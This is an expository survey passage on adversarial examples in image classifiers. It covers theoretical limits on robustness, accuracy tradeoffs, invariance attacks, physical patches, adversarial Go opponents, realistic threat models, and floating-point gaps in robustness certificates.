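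To examine these limits, Shafahi and colleagues considered enlarged handwritten digits, in which each MNIST pixel becomes a block of identical pixels. Doubling the width and height doubles both the image's l2 norm and the l2 perturbation needed to fool every possible classifier, so extra pixels alone do not make the task harder to defend. CIFAR-10 images were far easier to attack than digits enlarged to nearly the same number of pixels, which the researchers attribute to the greater variety of photographs. They conclude that the question in their title is "ill-posed", because the limit depends on the data, the norm and the attacker, and nobody knows the exact distribution of real images.

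Later work supports the view that the theorems need not apply to concentrated data. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) gives an example on a sphere in 100 dimensions where a simple classifier becomes quite robust once both classes occupy small regions. For MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covered 1% of the images but lay at an average l2 distance of 6.59. An ordinary network with a 0.7% error rate had errors at an average distance of 1.3, so errors that close are not inevitable on MNIST.

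Human vision is another reason for doubt, because a theorem about every classifier also covers people, who usually cope with perturbations that fool networks. At least one premise must therefore fail for them. The data may be concentrated in a small part of the input space, and people can also decline to name an object in an image of noise. The theorem would also not apply to a network that could abstain.

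Geometry explains how a model with a tiny error rate can still have an error near almost every input. But *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical text on deep learning, concludes that the sphere bound probably does not explain practical adversarial examples by itself, and the MNIST result supports this conclusion.

### Perceptual manifolds

Salvatore and colleagues also attribute adversarial examples to high dimension, but they mean the dimension of the network's perceptual manifolds. The perceptual manifold for a class is the set of all possible images that the network assigns to that class with more than 90% confidence. They argue that if the "cat" set extends in nearly every direction through the space of images, a photograph of a dog will usually be close to some part of it.

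To sample images that a network confidently assigns to a chosen class, researchers started from random noise, with every pixel value drawn evenly between 0 and 1. They then followed the gradient that raises the network's confidence in that class, keeping pixel values in range, and stopped once confidence passed 90%. For a standard network, the resulting images classified as cats still look like noise.

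One measure of dimension, the participation ratio, describes how evenly the samples vary in different directions. If λⱼ is the variance in direction j, it is

(Σλⱼ)² / Σλⱼ²

The ratio is 3 when three directions have equal variance, but 1.04 when one has a variance of 1 and the other two have 0.01 each. A second measure compares each sample's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours, which become more alike as dimension rises. This measure underestimates the dimension when there are too few samples, so the values for networks are lower bounds.

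| CIFAR-10, out of 3,072 dimensions | Participation ratio | Nearest-neighbour estimate |
|---|---|---|
| standard network | about 3,060 | at least 500 |
| most robust networks tested | about 250 | at least 150 |
| real photographs of one class | about 10 | about 20 |

The researchers derived two predictions: more robust networks should have lower-dimensional manifolds, and lower-dimensional manifolds should be further from a random image. Both correlations appeared in 18 CIFAR-10 networks, most of them from RobustBench, although none had been trained to reduce this dimension. In the most robust networks, a few of the lowest-dimensional classes even produced recognisable images of horses, dogs and deer. Robust ImageNet networks showed the same pattern.

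A toy calculation shows how dimension could affect distance. If the manifold is a randomly placed ellipsoid with d dimensions in a space of D, the expected squared distance from a random point is approximately

(D − d)/6 + max( 0, √(d/6) − R )²

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. In the paper's example with D = 3,072, the squared distance falls from about 500 when d is small to about 50 when d equals D.

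The correlations do not show that high dimension causes the vulnerability. Adversarial training might produce both robustness and a narrower set of confident images, in which case lowering the dimension another way might not help. The 18 networks are also not independent tests, because most of the robust ones were trained with variants of the same method.

The second correlation is also partly a product of how the samples were made. Random noise varies equally in all 3,072 directions. If a network is so easy to fool that a slight change to the noise makes it confident, the search stops early and the sample keeps nearly all its original variation. A short distance therefore leads almost automatically to a high participation ratio. The 90% threshold is also stricter for robust networks, which typically give only 60% to 70% confidence to photographs they classify correctly, while many standard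 networks give at least 95%. The robust networks' samples therefore come from a more extreme set.

The comparison with photographs is also uneven. A photograph of a cat still looks like a cat after a faint change in any of the 3,072 directions, so the set of all images that people would call cats strictly has 3,072 dimensions. The figures of 10 and 20 describe only the photographs in a dataset, which are a small part of that set. The study gives good evidence that networks confidently assign a class to vast numbers of images that people would not put in that class. It remains open whether this causes adversarial examples or is another result of the same failure.

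### A task where accuracy and robustness conflict

Even if robust networks are possible, they might have to be less accurate on ordinary inputs. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 ImageNet networks and reported that the more accurate ones tended to be easier to fool. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues constructed a task in which the conflict between robustness and accuracy is unavoidable.

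Each input has one reliable feature and d weak ones, and the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The reliable feature equals y 95% of the time and −y otherwise. Each weak feature is normally distributed with mean ηy and standard deviation 1. With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the sign of a single weak feature matches y only about 51% of the time, but the sign of the weak features' average matches y 99.9% of the time. An ordinary classifier will therefore rely on the average.

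An attacker who can change every value by 2η = 0.06 can shift the mean of each weak feature from ηy to −ηy. The weak features then look just like those of the other class, and their average predicts the correct class only 0.1% of the time. The reliable feature is either +1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 barely affects it.

No cleverer classifier can avoid the problem. On 5% of unaltered inputs, the reliable feature is wrong and only the weak ones point to the correct class. A classifier with 99% accuracy can make errors on at most a fifth of these, so when the two kinds of feature disagree it must usually side with the weak ones. Under attack they disagree on the 95% of inputs where the reliable feature is right. Siding with the weak features is now a mistake, and the classifier gets at most a fifth of those inputs right, or 19% of the total. The general bound is

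robust accuracy ≤ (1 − clean accuracy) · p / (1 − p)

where p is the reliability of the strong feature, here 0.95. A classifier with 96% clean accuracy can have at most 76% robust accuracy. One that uses only the reliable feature has 95% of both. More training data would not change these limits, because they follow from the distribution itself.

### Why image datasets need not force the conflict

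In that task, a permitted change can make an input as typical of the wrong class as it was of the right one. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, asked whether real images of different classes are that close together. They measured the l-infinity distance from each image to the nearest training image with a different label.

| Dataset | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image of another class | Smallest distance between training images of different classes | Budget ε |
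|---|---|---|---|
| subset of ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |

The SVHN and ImageNet figures exclude a few duplicate or very noisy images. In every row the distance is more than twice the budget, so the balls around images of different classes do not overlap. This is also true at the larger budgets commonly used for MNIST (0.3) and ImageNet (4/255).

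Yang and colleagues then proved that if any two classes are at least 2r apart, some classifier is both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust up to r. It assigns each input to the nearest class. An image moved by less than r is still within r of its own class and more than r from every other, so the classifier's answer stays the same. For the CIFAR-10 training images, r would be 0.106, or 27/255.

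The proof assumes that we know where every possible image of each class lies. A finite dataset does not provide that knowledge, and the nearest training image can easily have the wrong label. Separation in l-infinity is also a weak condition, because two images are 0.212 apart if a single colour value differs by 54 of the 255 brightness steps. The distance between photographs also does not guarantee that every image in between keeps its label. Bartoldson and colleagues found CIFAR-10 images that people no longer assigned to the original class after a change of 8/255, well inside the radius of 27/255.

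The result still rebuts the claim that standard image datasets force a trade-off between accuracy and robustness in principle. Mangal and colleagues extend this position to certification, arguing that when classes are separated, a model can be accurate, robust and efficient to certify. Tsipras and colleagues had allowed that an accurate and robust classifier might exist, but noted that networks may still get some of their accuracy from non-robust features and lose it when robust training removes those features.

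### What training results suggest

Yang and colleagues blame current training methods. The most robust networks in their experiments had much higher accuracy on training images than on test images. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, narrowed this gap for two training methods and improved accuracy on both unperturbed and adversarially perturbed images.

Later results fit fairly well with the view that poor generalisation caused much of the accuracy loss in robust networks. Between the PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network of 2017 and the leading one of 2024, accuracy under attack rose by about 29 points and clean accuracy rose by 6. If each gain in robustness required a fixed loss of clean accuracy, clean accuracy should have fallen. Most of the improvement came from training on more images and using larger networks, as one would expect if generalisation had been the problem.

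Robust networks still classify clean images less accurately than ordinary ones. The 2017 network was 7.9 points behind its ordinary counterpart, and the 2024 network is 5.9 points behind the best ordinary one. When the network and data are held fixed, putting more weight on robustness in the TRADES loss still lowers clean accuracy. The remaining gap could come from too little data and computing power, or from non-robust features that have no robust substitute. Current results do not distinguish between these explanations.

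## Where the perturbation set and the real threat differ

A claim about a norm ball assumes that the ball contains all the inputs that matter and no others. No attack or proof within the ball can test this. The correct label may change for some altered images inside the ball, and a model that keeps its original answer on those is wrong. Other changes preserve an image's meaning but move it far outside the ball, so they can fool a model without affecting its robust accuracy. Models also fail on inputs that nobody has perturbed.

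### Inside the ball with a different meaning

The usual adversarial example shows that a model is too sensitive to changes that don't matter. An invariance-based example shows the opposite problem, in which the model's answer stays the same even though a change to the input has changed the correct label.

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, introduced the idea with an image network that discards no information, so it can run backwards from its outputs to an image. On ImageNet, classification used only 1,000 of these outputs, the class scores. The researchers combined the class scores from one photograph with the remaining outputs from a second, then ran the network backwards. The resulting image looked like the second photograph, but the network gave it exactly the same 1,000 probabilities as the first. The network's error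 rate was 29.5%, close to the 30.4% of ResNet-18, a standard network, so it was not an unusually poor classifier. A gradient search produced similar images for an ordinary network that cannot run backwards.

Those changes had no size limit. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) reported that the problem also occurs within norm balls, and that models trained to be robust there are more vulnerable to it than undefended ones. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) provides the fullest test, using MNIST digits and human judges.

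For each of 100 test digits, the researchers' program searched for the closest training image of another class, allowing small rotations and shifts, and used it to alter the digit within the perturbation budget. One of them also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the budget. Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. An attack counted as successful if at least 70% of the people who saw the image gave it the same new label.

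| How the digit was altered | Budget | Share of images that people relabelled |
|---|---|---|
| by program, l0 | about 26 changed pixels on average | 55% |
| by program, l-infinity | 0.3 | 21% |
| by hand, l-infinity | 0.3 | 26% |
| by program, l-infinity | 0.4 | 37% |
| by hand, l-infinity | 0.4 | 88% |

The judges were reliable on ordinary digits, with unanimous answers for 98 of 100.

A budget of 0.4 is enough to change a digit because people read contrast. Someone editing a white digit on a black background can draw a new stroke with brightness 0.4 against a background of 0, and can also dim an old stroke to 0.6 and raise its surroundings to 0.4. The new stroke then has twice the contrast of the old one. A program that rounds each pixel to black or white would still recover the original digit, because rounding removes the new stroke and restores the old one.

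### A certificate for the wrong answer

Tramèr and colleagues tested these images on a network that Huan Zhang and colleagues had trained in 2019 to be easy to certify. Its certified accuracy on MNIST was 87% at an l-infinity budget of 0.4. It gave the original digit's label to 96% of the 100 images that a program had altered at that budget, which is roughly consistent with the certificates. But its labels matched the human labels on only 63% of those images (the paper's introduction gives 60%) and on only 12% of the images altered by hand.

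The certificates were mathematically correct. A certificate for an image x with label y proves that the model predicts y for every x′ in the ball. If people read some x′ in that ball as a different digit, the certificate also proves that the model misclassifies x′. Certified accuracy is therefore a lower bound on accuracy measured against the original labels, and is a lower bound on accuracy measured against the correct labels only if the correct labels stay constant over the ball.

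Tramèr and colleagues trained networks with PGD at l-infinity budgets from 0 to 0.4. Networks trained at larger budgets matched people's labels less often on the relabelled images, and even those trained at budgets below 0.1 did worse than an undefended network. On images relabelled at 0.3, the undefended network matched people's labels 33% of the time, and a network trained with PGD at that budget never did. These percentages come from a few dozen images at most, but the direction was the same for every robust model in the study.

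A normal test set doesn't reveal this failure because it contains few such images. MNIST digits are centred and cleaned up, which makes some crude patterns more useful than they would be for handwriting in general. For example, the number of pixels brighter than one half is a fairly good sign of an 8 in MNIST, and changing each pixel by up to 0.4 can't alter that number much unless many pixels are near the threshold. A network can rely on such patterns and score well on the test set under every permitted perturbation. When the researchers also rotated and shifted the training images, the networks agreed with people more often, but those trained to resist large perturbations still did worse than the undefended network.

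Mangal and colleagues state the assumption in a theorem about what certified accuracy guarantees. The theorem requires inputs with different labels to be at least 2ε apart, and the true label to be constant within ε of every ordinary input. Measuring a dataset can support the distance condition but not the label condition. Measurements by Yang and colleagues show that MNIST meets the distance condition at a budget of 0.3, yet people gave a different label to 21% of the digits the program had altered at that budget.

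The usual budgets for photographs are much smaller, and so is the problem. In the study by Bartoldson and colleagues, about 7% of the CIFAR-10 images attacked at 8/255 no longer clearly fit their original label. Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which changes of 25/255 reliably misled people about CIFAR-10 images, and other work in which a change of 16/255 made a cat look like a shower curtain, which is also an ImageNet class. Both changes are at least three times the usual budget for their dataset. Certifying robustness on photographs at such budgets would require a model to label some images wrongly.

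### Outside the ball with the same meaning

Many harmless changes are large when measured by a norm. Suppose the left half of a CIFAR-10 image is black and the right half is white. Shifting it sideways by one pixel flips a column of 32 pixels between black and white, changing 96 values by 1 each.

| Change to a 32 by 32 colour image | l-infinity size | l2 size |
|---|---|---|
| every value moves by 8/255 | 0.031 | 1.74 |
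| half-black, half-white image shifts by one pixel | 1 | 9.8 |
| white sticker of 5 by 5 pixels on a black area | 1 | 8.7 |

None of these would normally change what a person sees in a photograph. But an l2 ball would need a radius almost twenty times the usual 0.5 to include the one-pixel shift, and a ball that large would also contain many images of other things.

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, studied networks under rotations and shifts alone. They searched for harmful combinations by following the gradient, trying every point on a grid, or picking the worst of several random transformations. According to the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018), accuracy fell by 34% to 90% depending on the model and dataset, even though the networks' training had included randomly rotated and shifted images.

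The grid search beat the gradient search, the reverse of what happens with norm balls. A rotation and a shift are defined by three numbers, which are an angle, a horizontal distance and a vertical distance. A grid with 31 angles and five distances in each direction has 775 points, so an attacker can try them all without knowing anything about the model. A gradient search tends to get stuck at one of the loss's many local maxima over these three numbers. With only three numbers to search, spatial robustness is easier to measure than robustness in a ball with 3,072 dimensions, but a high score in that ball doesn't guarantee spatial robustness.

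### Printed patches and altered signs

An attacker who changes a physical object has different limits. She can cover part of the object with whatever she likes, but she cannot control the distance, angle or light at which a camera will see it. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Vulnerabilities*, a survey of attacks on vision systems, define physically realizable attacks by their ability to survive such variation, and list printed patches, eyeglass frames and textures for three-dimensional objects as examples. The attacker's problem is usually

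max over δ in M of E₍ₜ₎ [ L( f( t(x + δ) ), y ) ]

Here M is the set of changes the attacker can make, such as any pattern within the outline of a sticker. The expectation is over random transformations t, which imitate different viewpoints and lighting. She looks for the pattern that does the most damage on average over many simulated photographs, because a pattern that works in only one of them would be useless.

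In the best-known example, the 2018 paper *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign so that a classifier would read it as a speed limit sign. This worked in every photograph taken in the laboratory and in 84.8% of the video frames recorded from a moving car. The stickers are conspicuous, but a person still sees a stop sign. The classifier was a research model working on the sign alone, so the figures do not show how a self-driving car with a full perception system would have behaved.

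A patch attack changes few pixels, so the closest norm is l0. But l0 allows the changed pixels to lie anywhere in the image, while a sticker covers one connected area. A robustness claim covering every pattern in any square of a given size would describe the attacker better than a claim stated in any of the four usual norms.

### Distances closer to human judgement

One remedy for norms that poorly match what people see is to replace them with a better measure of visual similarity. Tramèr and colleagues illustrate the mismatch with an ImageNet photograph of a goldfinch. Replacing the bird with a pineapple changes the image by an l2 distance of 19. Random noise of the same l2 length, which averages about 12/255 per value over the 150,528 values of a full-size image, leaves the bird plainly visible.

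Guo and colleagues list several common measures. One, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, is the l2 distance on a logarithmic scale, so it would rank the pineapple and the noise as equal. The structural similarity index compares the brightness, contrast and structure of two images. Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) compares how a neural network's internal layers respond to the two images.

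In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020), Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi trained networks against perturbations that were small under an LPIPS-style distance. They then tested the networks with five kinds of attack not used in training: l2, l-infinity, spatial distortion, recolouring and changes to image compression. Accuracy against the worst of the five was more than double that of the next best model. This is decent evidence that a perceptual distance can cover a wider range of harmless changes than a single norm.

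Measuring distance with a similarity network does not provide a sound basis for certificates. Mangal and colleagues object that the distance then depends on a second network, which may itself have adversarial examples. An attacker could look for an image that fools the classifier and also makes the similarity network misjudge how far the image has moved. A proof about the classifier would then cover a different set of images from the one people assume it covers.

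Tramèr and colleagues give a more basic reason to doubt that a perfect distance is available. They call a distance aligned with human labels if, for every image, all images of the same class are closer to it than any image of another class. With such a distance, one could classify a new image perfectly by finding its nearest neighbour in a collection with one labelled image per class. Building an aligned distance is therefore at least as hard as solving the classification problem. An imperfect distance can still be useful, but its errors have to be measured against people's judgements, and an attacker will look for inputs where it is wrong.

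Changes with a simple description are easier to handle. A rotation can be described by a single number, its angle, even though it is not a small l2 or l-infinity perturbation of the pixels. Mangal and colleagues point to work that describes transformations by such numbers and bounds the numbers instead of the pixel changes. The claim "correct for every angle up to 10 degrees" is precise enough to prove, but it covers only rotations.

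### The cost of covering several norms

Another remedy is to keep the norms but require robustness under several at once. Tramèr and Boneh (2019) showed in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* that this can be impossible even when each kind of robustness is achievable separately.

Their argument uses nearly the same artificial task as the one by Tsipras and colleagues in the previous section, with one feature that is right 95% of the time and 10,000 weak ones. An l-infinity attacker with a budget of 0.06 can reverse the weak features but barely affects the reliable one. An l1 attacker with a budget of 2 can reverse the reliable feature but barely affects the weak ones. Wherever the reliable feature is right, she uses her whole budget to change it from +1 to −1 or from −1 to +1. If she used that budget on the weak features instead, their sum would move from about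 300 to 298, a change far smaller than its standard deviation of 100.

| Classifier relies on | Accuracy under the l-infinity attack | Accuracy under the l1 attack |
|---|---|---|
| the reliable feature | 95% | 0% |
| the weak features | 0.1% | 99.9% |

Combining the two kinds of feature doesn't help. Suppose the reliable feature points to +1 and the weak ones to −1. An l-infinity attacker may have changed the weak features of an input labeled +1, or an l1 attacker may have changed the reliable feature of an input labeled −1. Whichever label the classifier outputs, one of the attackers succeeds, so its best accuracy against both is about 50%, the same as guessing.

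Real data may not be like this, but Tramèr and Boneh found similar conflicts on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Every network they trained against several attacks was less robust to at least one of them than a network trained against that attack alone. On MNIST, training against l1, l2 and l-infinity attacks together gave only about 50% accuracy under all three, partly because the training caused gradient masking.

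Later methods have reduced the loss of accuracy but not eliminated it. In *RAMP*, Jiang and Singh (2024) fine-tuned CIFAR-10 networks for the usual l2 and l-infinity budgets and an l1 budget of 12. Their best network classified 53.3% of images correctly under all three types of perturbation. The best l-infinity networks of the same year scored above 73% at the l-infinity budget alone, though they were also larger and trained on far more data.

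The abstract of the April 2026 preprint *Auto-ART* reports a gap of 23.5 points between average and worst-case robustness over several norms. In the body, however, 23.5 points is the drop in accuracy from l-infinity alone to the worst of the norms tested, and the gap between the average and the worst is 11.2 points. The 23.5-point drop is a mean over only ten CIFAR-10 networks, all from the l-infinity leaderboard, and the l1 tests used a single attack. Its size also depends on the budgets, and there is no rule for choosing an l1 budget as demanding as l-infinity 8/255. The result fits with other evidence that l-infinity training leaves networks exposed to l1 attacks, but it is a poor measure of how exposed they are.

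MultiRobustBench, a wider comparison by Dai and colleagues in 2023, tested 16 defended models against nine types of attack, including spatial and colour changes, at 20 strengths each. When the attacker could pick the worst of the 180 combinations of type and strength for each model, every model did worse than random guessing. The strongest settings contribute a great deal to that result, so it is stronger evidence of the lack of any general defence than of what a likely attack would do.

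### When nobody has perturbed the input

Models also fail under distribution shift, when inputs differ from the training data for ordinary reasons. In 2019, Recht and colleagues collected a new ImageNet test set, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Existing models were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the new photographs.

Researchers often study such shifts by corrupting images artificially. ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich published in 2019, applies 15 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur, fog and compression, at five levels of severity. Yin and colleagues found in 2019 that adversarial training made networks more accurate on noisy and blurred images but less accurate on images with fog or altered contrast.

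Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, asked whether robustness to artificial changes carries over to natural ones. They tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. Since more accurate models usually do better on every test set, they measured what they called effective robustness:

effective robustness = accuracy on the shifted data − accuracy expected from performance on ordinary data

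If models with 75% accuracy on the ordinary test set typically get 63% on the new one, a model that gets 75% and 65% has an effective robustness of two points. Robustness to artificial changes, including adversarial perturbations, usually brought little or no effective robustness to natural shifts. Training on larger and more varied datasets was the main exception to the general lack of progress, but it still left most of the accuracy gap. A model's robust accuracy in a norm ball is therefore weak evidence about how it will handle images from a new camera or a new city.

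### Strong Go programs and weak opponents

The board game Go provides a clear case of an attack without a perturbation. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, a program that plays better than any human. They trained an opponent by playing it against a fixed copy of KataGo and rewarding it for beating that copy rather than for playing well in general. This training took less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

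An opponent trained to attack the Go program KataGo won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, yet human amateurs can beat this opponent. It mainly wins by luring KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then surrounding the ring. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it can no longer be saved, and loses the whole group. The attack also worked against other strong Go programs without further training, and human experts learned to carry it out without a computer.

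Every move in these games is legal, and there is no original position to measure a distance from. The corresponding perturbation set would be all the positions an opponent can reach by legal play. KataGo had played millions of games against itself, but those games contain few of the positions that a deliberately strange opponent creates.

Go should be a good setting for a defence because the rules are fixed and the programs are extremely strong. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences by training a new opponent against each.

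| Defence | Win rate of a newly trained opponent |
|---|---|
| training on hand-made positions of the known attack | 91% |
| repeated rounds of attack and retraining | 81% |
| a different type of network (a vision transformer) | 78% |

Some of these defences stopped the original attack, but the new opponents mostly found other versions of the same encircling trick, so the programs had learned to recognise particular examples rather than the general weakness. Similarly, training image models on one-step perturbations gave no protection against a longer search. For images, PGD covers the stated set well enough for adversarial training to work, but nobody has found a search that covers a Go opponent's options comparably well.

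### Five kinds of attacker

Whether a norm ball is the right perturbation set depends on what an attacker has to achieve. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) sorted attackers by the inputs they can use and looked for a realistic example of each type.

| What the attacker must submit | Who chooses the starting point | Example |
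|---|---|---|
| a change that nobody can notice | someone else | none found |
| any change that preserves the content | someone else | a pirated stream of a boxing match |
| any input that looks genuine | the attacker | a disguise that gets a banned person past cameras and guards |
| any input with a certain content or function | the attacker | spam or working malware |
| any input at all | the attacker | a fake face that unlocks a stolen phone |

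Being hard to notice often helps an attacker, but the researchers found no product or service for which it was essential. People watching a pirated match don't mind an obvious border around the picture as long as they can follow the game. A spammer can write a new message from scratch, so it doesn't have to resemble an existing one. The closest case to an exception may be one that Mangal and colleagues mention, in which a publisher alters a web page so that an ad blocker misses the advertisements. The publisher controls every pixel and wants the page to look normal, though a visible change would usually work as well.

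Gilmer and colleagues also examined the examples that defence papers had used as motivation. Someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over or cover it with a bag, without knowing any machine learning. A driver who wants to avoid speeding tickets gains little from a number plate that only a computer misreads, because a person may review the photograph.

"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" suggests a simple check on any claimed defence, the test set attack, in which the attacker submits unaltered inputs until the network misclassifies one. The leading CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench misclassifies 6.4% of unaltered images, so the attack takes about 16 attempts on average. The best ordinary network misclassifies only 0.5%, which raises the average to about 200 attempts and makes the robust network the easier target for this attacker.

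On MNIST they also attacked the adversarially trained network from Mądry and colleagues, which had withstood every attack within its l-infinity budget. When they changed only the background, leaving the digit and its immediate surroundings alone, the network's accuracy fell to 0%. Drawing a single random line across the image also fooled the network, typically after about six attempts.

Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's five authors, dissented from its view of test error. He argued that errors differ in how easily an attacker can find and repeat them, so a model with more errors overall may still be safer against someone who uses gradients. The choice between two models should then depend on how often attacks occur. If a robust model loses C points of accuracy on clean inputs and gains G points on attacked ones, it makes fewer errors overall once the share of attacked inputs exceeds

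p = C / (C + G)

In a comparison the paper reproduces, the threshold was 7.1%. For the 2017 CIFAR-10 networks in the section on adversarial training, C is 7.9 and G is 42.3, so p is about 16%. The formula weights all errors equally and assumes attackers stay inside the ball. If they can leave it, G is smaller and the threshold is higher.

### What attackers do in practice

The available evidence suggests that most real attackers use simple methods. *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"*, a position paper by Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), makes this argument and includes a case study of phishing pages, which imitate a company's website to steal passwords. Pages that evaded an image-based detector used tricks such as cropping, blurring or covering part of the company's logo. Gilmer and colleagues describe similar behaviour by video pirates, who crop the picture, film a television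 screen or hide a film inside a 360-degree video.

This evidence is biased, because a successful attack that nobody notices never becomes a case study. Attackers also choose the easiest method that works, so the absence of gradient attacks may only mean that easier attacks succeed. If defenders stopped cropping and blurring from working, attackers might find gradient methods worth the effort.

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry and compared their answers with the assumptions behind the six most studied kinds of attack. Each kind was possible in at least some of the companies' systems, but studies often assumed that the attacker had more information than she would have in practice. A survey like this can't show how often anyone tries these attacks.

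### Is small-norm robustness a minimal requirement?

Mangal and colleagues accept much of this criticism. They write that the norm-ball attacker is too weak, because real attackers don't have to keep their changes small, and also too strong, because few real attackers can set every input value freely. They still defend the norm ball as a minimal requirement for models in security-critical uses.

There is a good case for testing small perturbations. If a change is too small to alter the meaning of an image, a model that changes its answer has made a mistake, however the task is defined. An attacker who can make larger changes can also make small ones, so a model that fails this test will fail every more realistic test that includes it. There is little point in certifying a model against stickers and rotations if it cannot withstand a faint pattern. The small-perturbation test also has an exact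 definition, which allows proofs and fair comparisons. The set of all images that a person would see as the same has no exact definition, and for now any substitute requires trusting another model.

The argument depends on the claim that the attacker "can also make this one". Let B be the norm ball and T the set of inputs the real attacker can produce. Robustness over T implies robustness over B only if T contains B. T contains B when the attacker uploads a digital file and the system uses its values unchanged, as a content filter might. It may not when the attacker acts through a camera, a microphone or a file format.

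The linear model from the first section shows how far the perturbation set and the real threat can differ. An attacker who can change each input value independently by up to 8/255 can move the model's score by 0.96. Suppose instead that the attacker can only turn a lamp up or down, which changes every value by the same amount, and that half of the model's equal-sized weights are positive and half negative. The changes then cancel and the score stays the same. The model may therefore have no robust accuracy over the ball even though this attacker cannot change any of its answers. In a more realistic case, the PDF malware experiments by Biggio and colleagues, the attacker could add objects to a file but not safely remove them, so about half of the changes in a ball around the file were of no use to her.

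The "necessary but not sufficient" claim therefore holds for attackers who control the input values, but not in general. A physical attacker cannot produce many of the inputs in the ball and can produce many outside it, so neither low nor high robust accuracy shows whether she can succeed. Testing the changes she can make would be more informative, even if the result is only empirical.

Mangal and colleagues give another argument that doesn't depend on an attacker. They describe a model that labels a cat as a dog because the picture contains a tennis ball, which often appears with dogs but isn't what makes something a dog. A model that changes its answer because of a meaningless pattern must likewise be relying on something other than the object, which is a reason to distrust it even if nobody can exploit the fault. The norm ball works well for detecting such faults but is less useful for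 showing that they are absent. The MNIST network from Mądry and colleagues resisted small perturbations largely by removing faint pixel values, but failed completely when the background changed.

Gilmer and colleagues say that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy intended the norm ball in 2014 as a toy problem whose solution might lead to robustness more generally. By 2018, the best methods trained models directly for the chosen norm, and the resulting robustness did not seem to extend to other kinds of attack. Mangal and colleagues cite later work in which it sometimes did. Together with the results on natural shifts and on several norms, this suggests that some robustness carries over, but that nobody can rely on it without testing the change in question.

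## From a robustness certificate to a safety claim

A robustness certificate is a proof about a mathematical function, while a safety claim concerns a machine in use. Anyone who wants to argue from the certificate to the safety of the machine needs at least six premises:

1. The proof holds for the code that runs.
2. The attacker stays inside the perturbation set.
3. The correct answer is the same everywhere in the set.
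4. The model classified the certified input correctly, and nobody had already altered it.
5. The test inputs represent the inputs the system will meet in use.
6. A correct classification makes the whole system safe.

If any assumption linking a robustness certificate to a safety claim is false, the certificate can be valid and the system can still do harm. The previous section covered attackers who use perturbations outside the certified set, and perturbations inside the set that change the input's meaning. The argument can also fail in the software, at the certified input, between the test set and real use, or in the system around the model.

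### Proofs about real numbers and programs that round

Most verifiers treat a network as a function of real numbers, but computers round the result of each operation to a fixed number of digits. In single precision, which uses 32 bits per number, 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴, so 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0. In double precision, which uses 64 bits, it gives 1. The order of operations also matters, since 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1 in both formats. The network that runs therefore computes a slightly different function from the one in the proof, and that function can vary between machines.

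Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used this difference to refute the claims of MIPVerify, a complete verifier, about small MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. They lowered each test image's brightness until the verifier could only just certify it, then used the verifier to find the most harmful permitted perturbation. They then repeatedly added random changes of up to 0.0000002 to small patches of the perturbed image until the running network gave a different answer.

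The researchers tried the attack on 32 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, with five common ways of computing the network's convolution layers, for 320 cases in all. It succeeded in 82 of them, 16 on MNIST and 66 on CIFAR-10. A fast method with larger rounding errors accounted for 32 of the 82. The researchers had dimmed each image until its certificate barely held, so the success rate is not an estimate of how many ordinary certificates are false.

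Loose bounds give incomplete verifiers some accidental protection against false certificates. CROWN, for example, certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the dimmed ones. Jia and Rinard still designed a network that made CROWN issue a false certificate.

Lipschitz certificates are also loose, and that looseness might absorb rounding errors in the network's floating-point execution. Murray tested this in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026), using a certifier that other researchers had formally verified and that makes no rounding errors of its own. For normally trained networks, he found false certificates only at l2 radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. At the usual radii, a search around every certified test image found none.

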